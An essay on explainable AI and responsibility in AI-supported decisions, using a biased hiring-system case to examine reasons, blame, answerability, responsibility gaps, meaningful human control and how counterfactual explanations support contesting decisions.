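# Explainable AI and Responsibility When the Reasons Do Not Settle the Decision

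## Reasons, explanations and three kinds of responsibility

Explainable AI develops methods for letting people understand why an AI system produced a given output. Much of the demand for it comes from decision support systems, software that recommends a decision but leaves a person to make it. Such systems rank job applicants, estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime, and look for signs of cancer in medical images. The person who makes the decision usually owes somebody a reason for it, but many of these systems are black boxes, meaning that users can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow what happens in between. Whether explainable AI can supply the missing reasons is a question for philosophers as well as engineers, because it also depends on what a reason is and on what people want to know when they ask who is responsible.

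*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that later writers have taken up. Herbert, a personnel manager, has to fill an important management post, and his company has given him a decision support system. The system recommends excluding April, a Black woman, and Herbert excludes her. The recommendation came from the system's bias against Black women, but Herbert does not know this. The system is accredited, so he has good reason to think it has no such faults, and it does not explain how it reached its recommendation. If April asks why she did not get the job, he can tell her only that the system advised against her.

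Is that a reason, and if not, who owes her one? The question is harder to answer when there were also good reasons to hire her. In a fuller version of the story, in which Herbert and the system disagree about her, Baum and colleagues give April more relevant work experience than most applicants, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. A competent manager might weigh all this and still prefer someone else. If April had been plainly unfit for the post, Herbert could have given that as the reason without mentioning the system. But because she was not, he would have to say what counted against her and why it outweighed her merits, and he knows neither.

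### Three answers to one question

"Why did April's application fail?" can have several true answers, because people use the same words to ask different things.

One answer is a causal account of the computation. Suppose the system turns each application into a row of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned from past hiring, and adds up the results, and that April's total fell below the cut-off. That may be a complete and accurate account of what happened in the computer, and an engineer looking for a bug might want nothing else.

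Another answer gives a motivating reason, a consideration on which someone acted, whether or not it was a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. She may do it because the tax will reduce child obesity, or because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Herbert's motivating reason is that an accredited system advised against April. The system, in turn, advised against her because she is a Black woman. Software does not have motives as a minister does, but Baum and colleagues deliberately extend the term to it. In their functional sense, a piece of information is a system's motivating reason if it plays a certain role in determining the output, whether or not the system is aware of anything.

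A normative reason, finally, is a fact that counts for or against a decision, whether or not anyone has noticed it. April's work experience is a normative reason against rejecting her, while her race is not a reason either way. Normative reasons differ in strength, so what someone ought to do depends on how they weigh against one another. The encyclopedia gives the example of a joke that is funny but will embarrass someone. Its being funny is a reason to tell it, and the embarrassment is a reason not to. If neither reason defeats the other, one may tell the joke, but it is not true that one ought to.

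The same fact can serve as more than one of these answers. If April had really lacked experience, and Herbert had turned her down for that, her inexperience would have both motivated him and counted in favour of his decision. But just as often, a true answer to one question doesn't answer another. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of Othello, whose jealousy explains why he kills Desdemona but is not his reason for killing her. His reason, as he sees it, is that she has been unfaithful. Similarly, a score below the cut-off explains why April's application failed but doesn't show what in the application counted against her. Herbert could read thousands of correct weights and still not know whether her race affected the result.

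A motivating reason can also fail to be a normative one. "Because she is a Black woman" would truly state what produced the recommendation, but it would not justify it. The reverse failure, in which a good reason for a decision played no part in producing it, is easier to overlook. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) gives the example of April being found, after the event, to have forged her diploma. The forgery is a good reason not to hire her, but it played no part in the recommendation, so the right result was a coincidence. An employer defending a decision after a complaint can often find a respectable fact that would have supported it, but finding one is no evidence that it influenced the decision.

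People who demand Herbert's reasons generally want what philosophers call a reason explanation, an account of the considerations that led to the decision and the weight each of them had. These considerations are motivating reasons, which can be good or bad. Baum and colleagues prefer explanations that give motivating reasons because systems make mistakes, and an explanation limited to good reasons would leave out the bad ones Herbert needs to know about. Once he knows the reason for a recommendation, he can ask whether it was a good one.

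### Calling Herbert responsible

In Kozlovski's continuation of the story, April alleges discrimination, and a panel investigates and finds Herbert responsible. There is no system yet in this version. Herbert interviewed and ranked the candidates himself, gave the job to a woman called Abigail and turned April down. The panel could mean any of three things by "responsible". Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a full theory of moral responsibility has to distinguish them, and Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, matches each with a different question.

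A person is accountable for a decision if it can be fitting to blame or praise them for it. Blame is normally fair only if the person knew what they were doing and had control over it. When Herbert decides alone, he meets both conditions and has no excuse.

Being answerable for a decision means being the person others can ask to justify it. Herbert held the interviews and had the final say, so the panel may ask him for a justification, and he can reply, even if his reply is disgraceful. Kiener (2024) points out in *AI and Responsibility* that answering for one's conduct means explaining what good one saw in it. A report on the neurological causes of Herbert's decision would therefore not count as an answer, and neither would a printout of the system's weights.

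Attributability concerns whose decision it was. A decision is attributable to someone when it expresses their own value judgements. Zeiser's examples are the lenient judge who makes lenient decisions and the careful doctor who makes cautious diagnoses. The panel learns from Herbert's decision that he holds a candidate's race and sex against her.

In ordinary life the three questions tend to have the same answer, although a manager sometimes takes the blame for an employee's decision. Some philosophers doubt that there are three kinds of responsibility. Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, defends a unified account. On this account, as Zeiser reports it, the only kind of responsibility is being open to demands for justification. The distinction is still worth keeping for cases like Herbert's, because the three questions no longer have the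 same answer once he follows the system.

On blame, Baum and colleagues hold that a person is responsible for an action under a given description only if she is in a position to know that the description fits. If someone flips a switch to turn on the light and, through an unforeseeable combination of circumstances, electrocutes a neighbour, she is responsible for flipping the switch but not for electrocuting the neighbour, even though these are the same action. Herbert likewise knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not to blame for the discrimination. He is also not to blame for his ignorance, because the accreditation gave him good grounds for trust.

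That last stipulation matters because Herbert might well deserve blame if he relied on a system that nobody had ever checked. Zeiser allows that someone who relies on a black box may be unable to justify the decision and still be blameworthy for negligence.

Answerability is less clear-cut. Kozlovski thinks Herbert loses this too, because he can explain why he followed the recommendation but not why the system made it. He becomes in effect a messenger for the system's verdict. Buddeberg (2026) similarly concludes in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that if no one understands how a system reached its result, human intermediaries can at best explain what they meant to use it for.

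But Kiener requires only that someone be the right person to ask, not that they have an answer. On his account, which he concedes most philosophers do not share, a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type, even if they did nothing wrong. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not at fault, but he owes the parents an account of what happened and cannot dismiss it as nothing to do with him. By that test Herbert is still answerable, because he turned April down and his job included guarding against discrimination. This seems the better description of his position. April is right to put her question to him, and he can say that he acted in good faith, but he cannot tell her what counted against her.

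On attributability, Kozlovski thinks it would be highly unfair to conclude from this episode that Herbert is a racist, and this seems right. The value judgement that determined the outcome for April was not his. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It arises when a decision-maker uses a tool that presupposes certain values, those values significantly influence the outcome, and the decision-maker has never endorsed them. The choice to defer was still Herbert's own, but it shows a willingness to trust accredited software, which is much less blameworthy than prejudice.

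### The responsibility gap

If Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination, perhaps somebody else is. The worry that nobody may be to blame is called the responsibility gap, a term from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias argues that responsibility for ordinary machines follows control. The operating manual specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who uses the machine as the manual describes accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does not behave as specified, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

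Machines that learn upset this arrangement because the rules they follow can change while they are in use. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and uses these records to steer. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't command this, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle's decisions relied on data it had gathered only after landing. Nobody had enough control over what the vehicle did to take responsibility for it. More generally, a responsibility gap is a harm for which someone should be responsible although nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

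Herbert's case has the same outcome but a different cause. He has control, at least in the sense that he could have ignored the advice and kept April in the running, but he lacks knowledge. Putting a person at the end of the process may thus deal with the problem Matthias described but leave a second one, which explainable AI might solve.

Kiener denies that there is a gap. He argues that software engineers, testers, compliance officers and users all play a part in an accident with a self-driving vehicle, so the difficulty is an abundance of responsible people. His view conflicts less with the argument from lack of control than it seems to, because he means answerability and that argument is mainly about blame. Several people may owe April an answer even if none of them deserves her resentment.

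### Kinds of explanation

Computer scientists can offer several things to someone in Herbert's position. The most direct is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow without help, such as a short decision tree or a points score. For more complex models, the usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact, generally by approximating the model.

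Some post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which estimate how much each item of input contributed to the output. One might show that April's postcode counted heavily against her. Others are counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in the input that would have changed the result, such as a different postcode that would have kept April on the list. Language models can also write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary sentences that appears to lead to the answer. An explanation is faithful if it names what really produced the output. Herbert could give April any of these explanations, but even a fluent one may be unfaithful, and then what he told her would be false.

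## The argument that a responsible decision-maker needs the system's reasons

Suppose Herbert could get a faithful explanation of the recommendation against April. Does he need one? People often act on advice they cannot check, and nobody calls a patient irresponsible for taking the tablets that a competent doctor prescribed. But Herbert is deciding about someone else, and deciding well is his job. Baum and colleagues argue that a person in his position often cannot be responsible for the decision without access to the system's reasons. By "responsible" they mean accountable. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

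1. When an AI-supported decision does serious moral harm, somebody should be responsible for it.
2. If a system makes the decision by itself, often nobody is, because developers and employers could not foresee the particular output.
3. So a person should make the decision, and the system should only advise.
4. That person is responsible only if they are in a position to know what the decision amounts to, for instance that it is an act of discrimination.
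5. When the system's advice influences the decision, they are often in that position only if they can find out why the system gave it.
6. So the system's reasons should be available to the person who decides.

Baum and colleagues claim that having a human decision-maker with access to the system's reasons is one good way to ensure that somebody is responsible, and in some contexts perhaps the only way. Their claim does not imply that every AI system must be explainable.

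### Does somebody have to be responsible?

One argument for the first premise is based on incentives. Herbert will decide more carefully if he can expect blame for a discriminatory decision. An opponent might reply that blaming the system's makers would work just as well. Baum and colleagues answer that if only the makers risked blame, many companies could use the system carelessly for as long as it stayed on the market.

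Their other ground is justice. They compare April with Berta, who was harmed by a natural disaster. If the responsibility gap stays open, the two are in the same moral position, since both were harmed and neither can blame anyone. But many people helped set up and use the system that harmed April, so it seems that she, unlike Berta, should have someone to blame. Baum and colleagues accept that it would help if somebody could answer for the decision and regret it, but they think a victim of discrimination should also be able to resent someone fittingly and demand amends.

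This second ground is somewhat odd. If an explanation reveals the bias before Herbert decides, he can keep considering April, so nobody wrongs her and she has nobody to resent. That is surely the best outcome. The case for explanations therefore seems to rest more on preventing wrongs than on identifying someone to blame, which fits the argument from incentives better than the argument from justice.

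Some philosophers deny that a gap in blame is always a problem. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) discuss in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took all reasonable precautions. Society accepts that nobody is to blame, and they think it may accept the same of AI, provided that the risk to each person is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they object that this proposal restates the problem, because nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for systems that are so hard to predict, and that it risks leaving the answer to engineers.

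Baum and colleagues allow some exceptions. If self-driving cars turn out to be clearly safer than human drivers, and emergencies leave no time to hand over control, it may be right to let the car decide and accept the responsibility gap. They also make an exception for film recommendations, where too little is at stake to justify the effort. They refuse to make one for autonomous weapons. The first premise is therefore a presumption that other considerations can outweigh. It still holds for hiring a manager, because that decision is not trivial and does not have to be made in seconds.

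### Direct and indirect responsibility

If nobody at the company decided to reject April, somebody may still be indirectly responsible. A person is indirectly responsible for an outcome when they are directly responsible for something that led to it, such as their own ignorance or loss of control. A manager who bought an untested hiring system to save money would be indirectly responsible for the discrimination that followed.

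Baum and colleagues doubt that indirect responsibility will usually fill the gap. The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the blame might lie with the company that built the car, the one that supplied its laser sensors or the one that deployed it, and then with a particular person at that company. Developers may also be unable to foresee the harm. A bias may appear only when several features combine in an unusual way, and developers often cannot test for it because their data do not record characteristics such as sexual orientation. They may even have done nothing wrong, if they built the least biased system possible and it still puts a few applicants at an unfair disadvantage.

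But blame may not require foresight of the particular output. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a properly trained military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system that goes on to kill civilians unlawfully. He could not have predicted these deaths, but he knew the kind of risk he was taking and can fairly be blamed. They say the same of a manager at a car company who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. These examples show that the second premise fails whenever employers understand a serious risk and accept it. They support April's case less, because the company that turned her down had an accredited system and good grounds for thinking it fair.

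As a remedy, Baum and colleagues propose a "human in the loop", a person who sees each recommendation and makes the decision. This person is easy to find when people look for someone to blame. After an Uber car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the most obvious candidate was the operator on board, who was supposed to step in if something went wrong. But being easy to find does not make someone responsible, and a person with no real power over the outcome is only a scapegoat.

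An experiment on drone oversight bears on how much power a responsible decision-maker needs. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six, or a simulated AI greyed out some of those it had classed as unsafe and left four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the crash. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. Participants could also reject every action on the screen, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, presumably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

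The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. Still, it suggests that a person who can only approve a recommendation is poorly placed to be responsible for the decision, and that even a modest choice makes a difference. Participants made better decisions only in the group that had no choice left, which is awkward for those who want to keep a human in the loop.

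### Knowing what the decision amounts to

Herbert has a choice, but the fourth premise also requires knowledge. Philosophers call this requirement the epistemic condition on responsibility. Herbert does not meet it, which excuses him from blame for discriminating against April. If an explanation showed him that the system had counted her race and sex against her, he would know that following its advice meant discriminating, and he could no longer plead ignorance.

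Real systems seldom give such explicit explanations. A more likely one would list her university, hobbies and postcode. Baum and colleagues think this may be enough. Herbert might notice that the university is historically Black and that the postcode belongs to a mostly Black neighbourhood, and he could then check how the system ranks similar candidates from elsewhere. He would not be certain of discrimination, but he would have grounds to suspect it. If he knows too little about biased software to become suspicious, the fault may lie with whoever failed to prepare him for his job.

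For Baum and colleagues, Herbert only has to be able to tell that his decision may very well be discriminatory. But in the longer version of their story, he already knows that accredited systems can have hidden faults, so he is aware of some risk without any explanation. The difference an explanation makes must therefore be one of degree. Knowing that software can be biased gives him no special reason to doubt this recommendation, whereas a suspicious postcode does. Even so, the excuse will become weaker for a manager who keeps following unexplained advice in a field where biased systems are a familiar problem.

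### When Herbert and the system disagree

Herbert's ignorance is a more serious problem in the longer version of the story. He has read the ten best applications himself and put April among the top three. The system also places her in the top ten but leaves her off its list of three. Herbert's reasons for preferring her are good but not conclusive, so a contrary recommendation could reasonably make him doubt his judgement.

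Herbert can think of two explanations. The system may have a bug, or a bias against Black women, in which case he is right and should keep April. Or it may have seen something that he missed. Baum and colleagues suppose that it relied on the same qualifications that impressed him, but had detected that applicants who combine them tend to leave soon for better jobs. Each qualification alone would be a reason to hire her, but together they count against her. Herbert cannot tell which explanation is true. If he keeps April, he may be harming the company, and if he drops her, he may be wronging her. Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision is arbitrary either way, and that he is not directly responsible for it. Even if Herbert maliciously wanted to give the company a bad manager, he would not know which choice would do so.

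Such disagreements matter even if they are rare, because a system that always agreed with Herbert would not improve his decisions. Baum and colleagues therefore pose a dilemma. If the system agrees with him, or his own reasons are conclusive, its advice is pointless. If it disagrees and his reasons are not conclusive, the advice might improve his decision, but without an explanation it takes away the knowledge he needs to be responsible.

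Both sides of this dilemma are somewhat overstated. Agreement can be useful, just as a second doctor who independently reaches the same diagnosis gives the first more confidence in it. An unexplained disagreement may still prompt Herbert to reread April's file or ask a colleague. But he cannot compare his reasons with the system's, so if rereading the file leaves his opinion unchanged, he still faces an unexplained disagreement.

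Herbert might instead ask whether he or the system has been right more often. If the system has a much better record, deferring to it is not arbitrary. Baum and colleagues concede this, and say that it makes the problem less serious where such records exist. They reply that the two records may be equally good, and that for some tasks it is hard to establish a record at all. A later biopsy can show whether a scan was read correctly, but in hiring, nobody finds out how April would have done in a job she did not get. A good record would not help much with the charge of discrimination either, because a system can do well overall and still fail a small group of applicants. Herbert would have a reason to defer to the system in general, but he could not tell whether April's case was an exception.

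Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, defend a similar conclusion without relying on blame. On their view, people who owe each other moral duties must be able to share reasons. A bank employee who grants a loan because the applicant's income comfortably covers her debts can give her that reason. If he just endorses the output of an opaque system, the only reason he can offer is that the system recommended it, and he has become its instrument. This goes too far as a general claim about deference, because a reliable expert's advice can be a good reason for acting. The claim is more convincing for people like the bank employee and Herbert, whose role is to assess the applicant and not just to pass on an assessment.

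### Disagreements of fact and of relation

To settle his disagreement with the system, Herbert has to find out where it comes from. Baum and colleagues distinguish two sources. One is a disagreement of fact, in which he and the system start from different information. Herbert may believe that April has more relevant experience than the other candidates, while according to the system's data she has less. In this case the explanation must state the information the system relied on, so that Herbert can check the file and either correct his belief or discover that the system had the wrong data.

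In a disagreement of relation, both sides start from the same facts but treat them differently. They may give a reason different weights, or disagree about whether something is a reason at all. They may also disagree about modifiers, which are facts that change the force of a reason. A disabler cancels a reason, an attenuator weakens it and an intensifier strengthens it.

Baum and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the example in which April studied at Yale only because her mother bribed the university to admit her. Both Herbert and the system have this information. For both, the bribe is a disabler, meaning that her time at Yale no longer counts in her favour. The system also treats the bribe as a reason against hiring her, because it suggests a lack of integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples in this version, treats it as a reason to hire her, because it suggests a rich and well-connected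 family that could be useful to the company.

To sort this out, Herbert needs an explanation that states which pieces of information counted for or against the recommendation, which of them modified the force of others, and how strong each reason was. A counterfactual explanation would not be enough. If he learned only that the system would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he could not tell whether the bribe had cancelled a reason in her favour, counted against her, or done both. The difference matters to him because he agrees with the system that the bribe cancelled a reason in her favour, but disagrees that it counted against her.

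Baum and colleagues want a system to explain itself the way people usually explain their own actions, by mentioning one or two important considerations and giving more detail on request. They admit that a complex model may contain nothing that resembles reasoning, or reasoning that no human could follow, and suggest approximating it with a simpler model to which one can attribute reasons. Researchers disagree about whether existing methods provide reasons in this sense.

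An explanation can show Herbert where his judgment differs from the system's without settling which is right. He can look up April's experience if that is in question, but if the facts are agreed and the difference is over how heavily to weigh her experience against the risk of her leaving, he must still judge which weighting is right. Kozlovski objects that in some cases the reasons themselves do not favour either answer.

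### Whether explanations can close the gap

In *Is explainable AI responsible AI?* (2024), Isaac Taylor finds that all existing explanation techniques have significant limits as ways to close the responsibility gap. He concludes that different circumstances may call for different techniques, including some that nobody has developed yet. He challenges the idea that the gap arises because people don't know what a system will do in future, and that explanations would solve this. One reason for doubt is that an account of why the system ranked April low may help Herbert with April, but it gives the company little idea of how the system will treat the next thousand applicants. Taylor's conclusion is compatible with the argument of Baum and colleagues, who say what kind of explanation a decision-maker needs and leave producing it to future research. But if he is right, companies cannot yet meet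 that need by installing an explanation tool. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025), Robbins goes further and argues that there is never an ethical need for the explanations that can be provided.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had earlier called explainability "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for closing responsibility gaps. They argue that it is not sufficient because much of the obscurity lies in organisations. When many people and several companies share in a decision, even a perfectly transparent algorithm will not show who was supposed to do what. An explanation may also come only after the harm, or make sense only to a few specialists. And even a person who understands the system may lack the power or motivation to act.

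They think an explanation is not necessary either, because of cases like the commander's. He is to blame for deploying a system he knew was unpredictable, even without an explanation of how it works.

These claims conflict less with Baum and colleagues' argument than they seem to. The commander is indirectly responsible, through his decision to deploy the system, whereas Baum and colleagues ask what makes someone directly responsible for a single decision. The two sides also mean different things by an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have in mind a user who can study how the system mathematically turns inputs into outputs, and Herbert could learn nothing from an explanation of that kind. Their point about organisations still applies, though, because even the best account of the system's reasons will be useless to a manager who has two minutes per applicant and a superior who dislikes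 exceptions.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci instead favour meaningful human control, an idea that began in the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a philosophical account of the idea with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires that the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The hiring system fails this test if April's rank would stay the same with ten more years of experience but would rise if she were white. Testers can discover such a failure without knowing how the system works internally, by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ in one respect.

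Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system to know enough about what it can and cannot do. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour, and be able to act accordingly. This person need not be the one who makes the individual decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the legal process in the Uber case relied on too narrow an idea of control and concentrated on the operator. They would widen the search to include companies and regulators.

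This account is better than the argument from the epistemic condition at identifying responsible people who don't use the system themselves, but it doesn't settle whose reasons a system should track. The company wants a manager who will stay, while April wants a fair hearing, and a system that perfectly tracked the company's wishes might track some disgraceful ones. The decision-maker also still has to understand the advice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that a doctor who uses AI for a diagnosis must understand how it works if she is to explain the diagnosis to her patient. They call this duty to explain oneself moral accountability, and it is close to answerability. Télécom Paris' *Clarifying the moral foundation of explainable AI* (2022) concludes that explainable AI is necessary for meaningful human control, because people cannot take responsibility for actions they cannot justify.

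More recent systems make it harder to defend another part of the original argument, the premise that a person should make each decision. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions by themselves. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve every message, the agent would be of little use, but if she only checked the overall pattern occasionally, she would notice some harms too late. They propose that she set out in advance the rules and values the agent must observe and when it must refer a matter to her. She would then inspect its records and justifications afterwards and revise the rules.

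The paper presents this as a form of tracking that concerns what it calls distal reasons, such as a person's long-term plans and the standards of her profession, rather than proximal reasons for doing one particular thing now. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to track its owner's wish to get home safely rather than quickly.

The kind of responsibility changes as well. In 2022 Baum and his co-authors wanted someone who could be blamed for a decision and who therefore had to understand it. The research leader is instead strictly answerable, much like Kiener's lorry driver, because she had the chance to take precautions. Explanations still matter to her, but mainly for finding out what went wrong and improving the rules. Herbert's decisions are few and separate enough to review one at a time, so the earlier argument still applies to him. It would apply much less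 to a company that let an agent run all its recruitment.

### Blaming the system that explains itself

All these proposals are meant to lead responsibility back to people. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue that post-hoc explanations may instead lead the public to direct blame away from them. When people blame someone, they respond to the reasons on which that person acted. A system that gives reasons for its decisions resembles someone who acted on them, so people may see its decisions as intentional. They may also think the system more capable than one that gives no reasons, and people tend to blame those who seem capable of preventing a harm. If a hiring system gives a more convincing explanation for rejecting April, people may think less about the company that built it.

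People could also blame April herself. A counterfactual explanation can suggest that she could have changed the result, even though often she could not. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan for lack of collateral, she cannot use that information unless she has a way to get some. Lima and colleagues fear that designers will exploit both effects, since they choose what an explanation contains and have an interest in directing attention away from themselves.

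People do blame AI systems. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two experiments with 200 participants each, using bail cases adapted from real ones in Broward County, Florida. An AI or a human advised on bail in one experiment and made the decision in the other. Participants blamed the AI about as much as a human in the same role and expected both to justify their decisions, although they were less inclined to give the AI duties or authority. In the drone experiment, participants held the AI as responsible as its developers. But neither study compared a system that gave explanations with one that did not. The claim that explanations increase the blame is plausible, but it is inferred from research on how people judge one another and how readily they trust explained advice.

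If the inference is right, it is a particular problem for reason explanations. Baum and colleagues say that a system has motivating reasons only in a functional sense, but someone who reads that the system "rejected April because..." is unlikely to keep this in mind. Different wording may help. Lima and colleagues recommend that explanations avoid presenting the system as an agent, and that designers test them on the people who will receive them. They prefer interpretable models where possible, because making a model understandable from the start draws attention to the choices of the people who built it.

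They also point to a legal risk for people in April's position. Under US labour law, a worker who alleges deliberately unequal treatment has to prove it. An explanation that seems to help her do so may leave the burden of proof with her, even though she neither controls nor understands the system.

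## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

An explanation that helps Herbert decide responsibly may be of little use to April, who wants to know whether she can get the decision changed. She can accept the refusal and try to get a better result next time, which computer scientists call recourse. Or she can contest it, which means arguing that the decision was wrong and asking someone to review it.

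Suppose Marta applies for housing benefit, and the benefits office replies that she would have qualified with 40 euros less income a month. This is useful for recourse, because she may qualify next month if she works a few hours less. But it gives her very little basis for contesting the refusal. The office may have counted a returned rental deposit as income. It may have used the income limit for people who live alone, although she has a daughter. The limit itself may be lower than the law allows. Her income may even be irrelevant, because she applied for a supplement open to every disabled tenant. The statement about the 40 euros would be true in all these cases, since it describes only what the office's software would have done with a lower income.

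In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish seeking recourse from contesting a decision by what the person believes. A loan applicant who seeks recourse agrees that she would probably not have repaid the loan, and wants to know how to improve her chances of repaying and change the bank's decision. An applicant who contests the refusal believes that she would have repaid the loan, and wants the bank to correct its decision.

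*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving a person information she can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error that warrants a review, not prove that the decision was wrong. Huang and Grote distinguish contestability from justifying a model, which concerns whether anyone should use it at all. Experts can answer that question for the whole population by testing the model's reliability and fairness, whereas contestability concerns one decision about one person, who usually has to find the error herself. The office that made the decision may not want to help her, because it could lose money or public trust over an error.

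### How a counterfactual explanation is built

The statement about the 40 euros is a counterfactual explanation. To produce one, an algorithm searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would reverse the decision. It only has to try different inputs and observe the outputs, so nobody needs to understand how the model works. Counterfactual explanations are therefore easy to produce, and most people find them easy to understand.

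However, the designer has to define "similar", because there is no natural scale for comparing a change of 40 euros in income with a second child or a move to another district. A different definition can produce a different explanation. Many counterfactuals are also true at once. Marta might have qualified with either a higher rent or a lower income. Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem.

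The choice of counterfactual matters more for contesting a decision than for recourse. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an applicant called Kenji would have got a job with one more year of experience, which is the smallest change on the chosen scale. He would also have got it if he had been white. An employer who tells him only about the experience is telling the truth but leaving out what he most needs to know. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even though it is not the smallest change.

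For recourse, an explanation should mention things that people can change, such as savings or qualifications. But a complaint of discrimination often depends on features that people cannot easily change, such as race, sex and age. A tool designed to give practical advice therefore tends to leave out the evidence that a complainant needs, even if nobody intends to hide it. An employer who does intend to hide it can choose a harmless counterfactual from the many true ones.

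### Which challenges a counterfactual can support

Counterfactuals are most useful for showing discrimination. If April learned that she would have made the list had she been white, she could demand a review on that ground alone. Indirect discrimination is harder to show. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whose applications for low-skilled service jobs failed after he took personality tests. He needed to know that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he also had to show that his illness had lowered his score and that it did not affect his ability to do the job.

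Even direct discrimination can be hard work to detect. A system might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. She would have to test changing both at once to find this out. With two suspect features, each with one alternative, there are three possible changes to test, and with ten such features there are 1,023.

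A person can also object that a generally sound pattern does not fit his case. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is a vegan. The prediction is reasonable for most vegans, whose diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, you would not be at high risk" shows him which pattern the model relied on. He can then explain why it does not apply to him, but only if he already knows a good deal about iron, anaemia and his own illness.

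Counterfactuals are a poor way to find errors in the data. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She would notice the mistake if the bank happened to tell her what lower ratio would have been enough, and her real ratio was already below it. If it told her instead that a larger deposit would have been enough, she would learn nothing about the mistake. It would be simpler to show her the file and ask whether it is correct. Marta likewise needs to see the income figure the office used and how the office arrived at it.

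Huang and Grote propose letting people ask a model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. Behm could then have asked about his test score instead of waiting for the employer to mention it. The number of questions would need a limit, because someone who could ask thousands might reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. The proposal is sensible, but it replaces a cheap automatic message with a trained person's time, which gives up much of what made counterfactuals attractive. Huang and Grote accept this and leave open how much cost is tolerable.

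### What would show that the decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues ask for stronger evidence, enough to overturn a decision rather than only start a review. They begin with the decision-maker's goal. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so they call its decision "normatively correct" if it gives a loan to someone who will repay or refuses one to someone who will not. "Normatively" here refers to the bank's own principles, which need not be morally good.

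The bank cannot know whether an applicant will repay, so it lends when the probability of repayment is high enough. Let *p(x)* be the true probability that people with features *x* repay, and *τ* the bank's threshold. A decision is "epistemically correct" if it approves the loan when *p(x) > τ* and refuses it otherwise. In practice the bank does not know *p* and cannot be certain of *x*, so it uses a model's estimate of the probability and the data it has on file. An applicant therefore has grounds to contest the decision if the bank misjudges whether she will repay, or if the decision differs from the one her true features warrant.

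Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the common explanation methods show much less than either of these things, even when people combine them with correct intuitions about how decisions should be made. Suppose a bank refuses one applicant, and a counterfactual reveals that it would have approved another who is almost identical. If the two should get the same answer, one of the answers must be wrong, but it may be the approval. The applicant has shown that the model makes a mistake in or near her own case, but not that her refusal was the mistake.

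They reach a similar result for LIME, a method that approximates a model near one case with a simple weighted sum. LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances, which seems absurd. If the approximation is close enough and her intuition is right, the model must misestimate some probability near her case, but the error may be too small to change any decision. A third method, Anchors, searches for conditions that almost guarantee a given output. It too can reveal a wrong decision in a similar case without showing that hers was wrong. People's intuitions are also often mistaken. For example, a lender may have good reason to treat two nearly identical applicants differently if one is 17 and the other 18.

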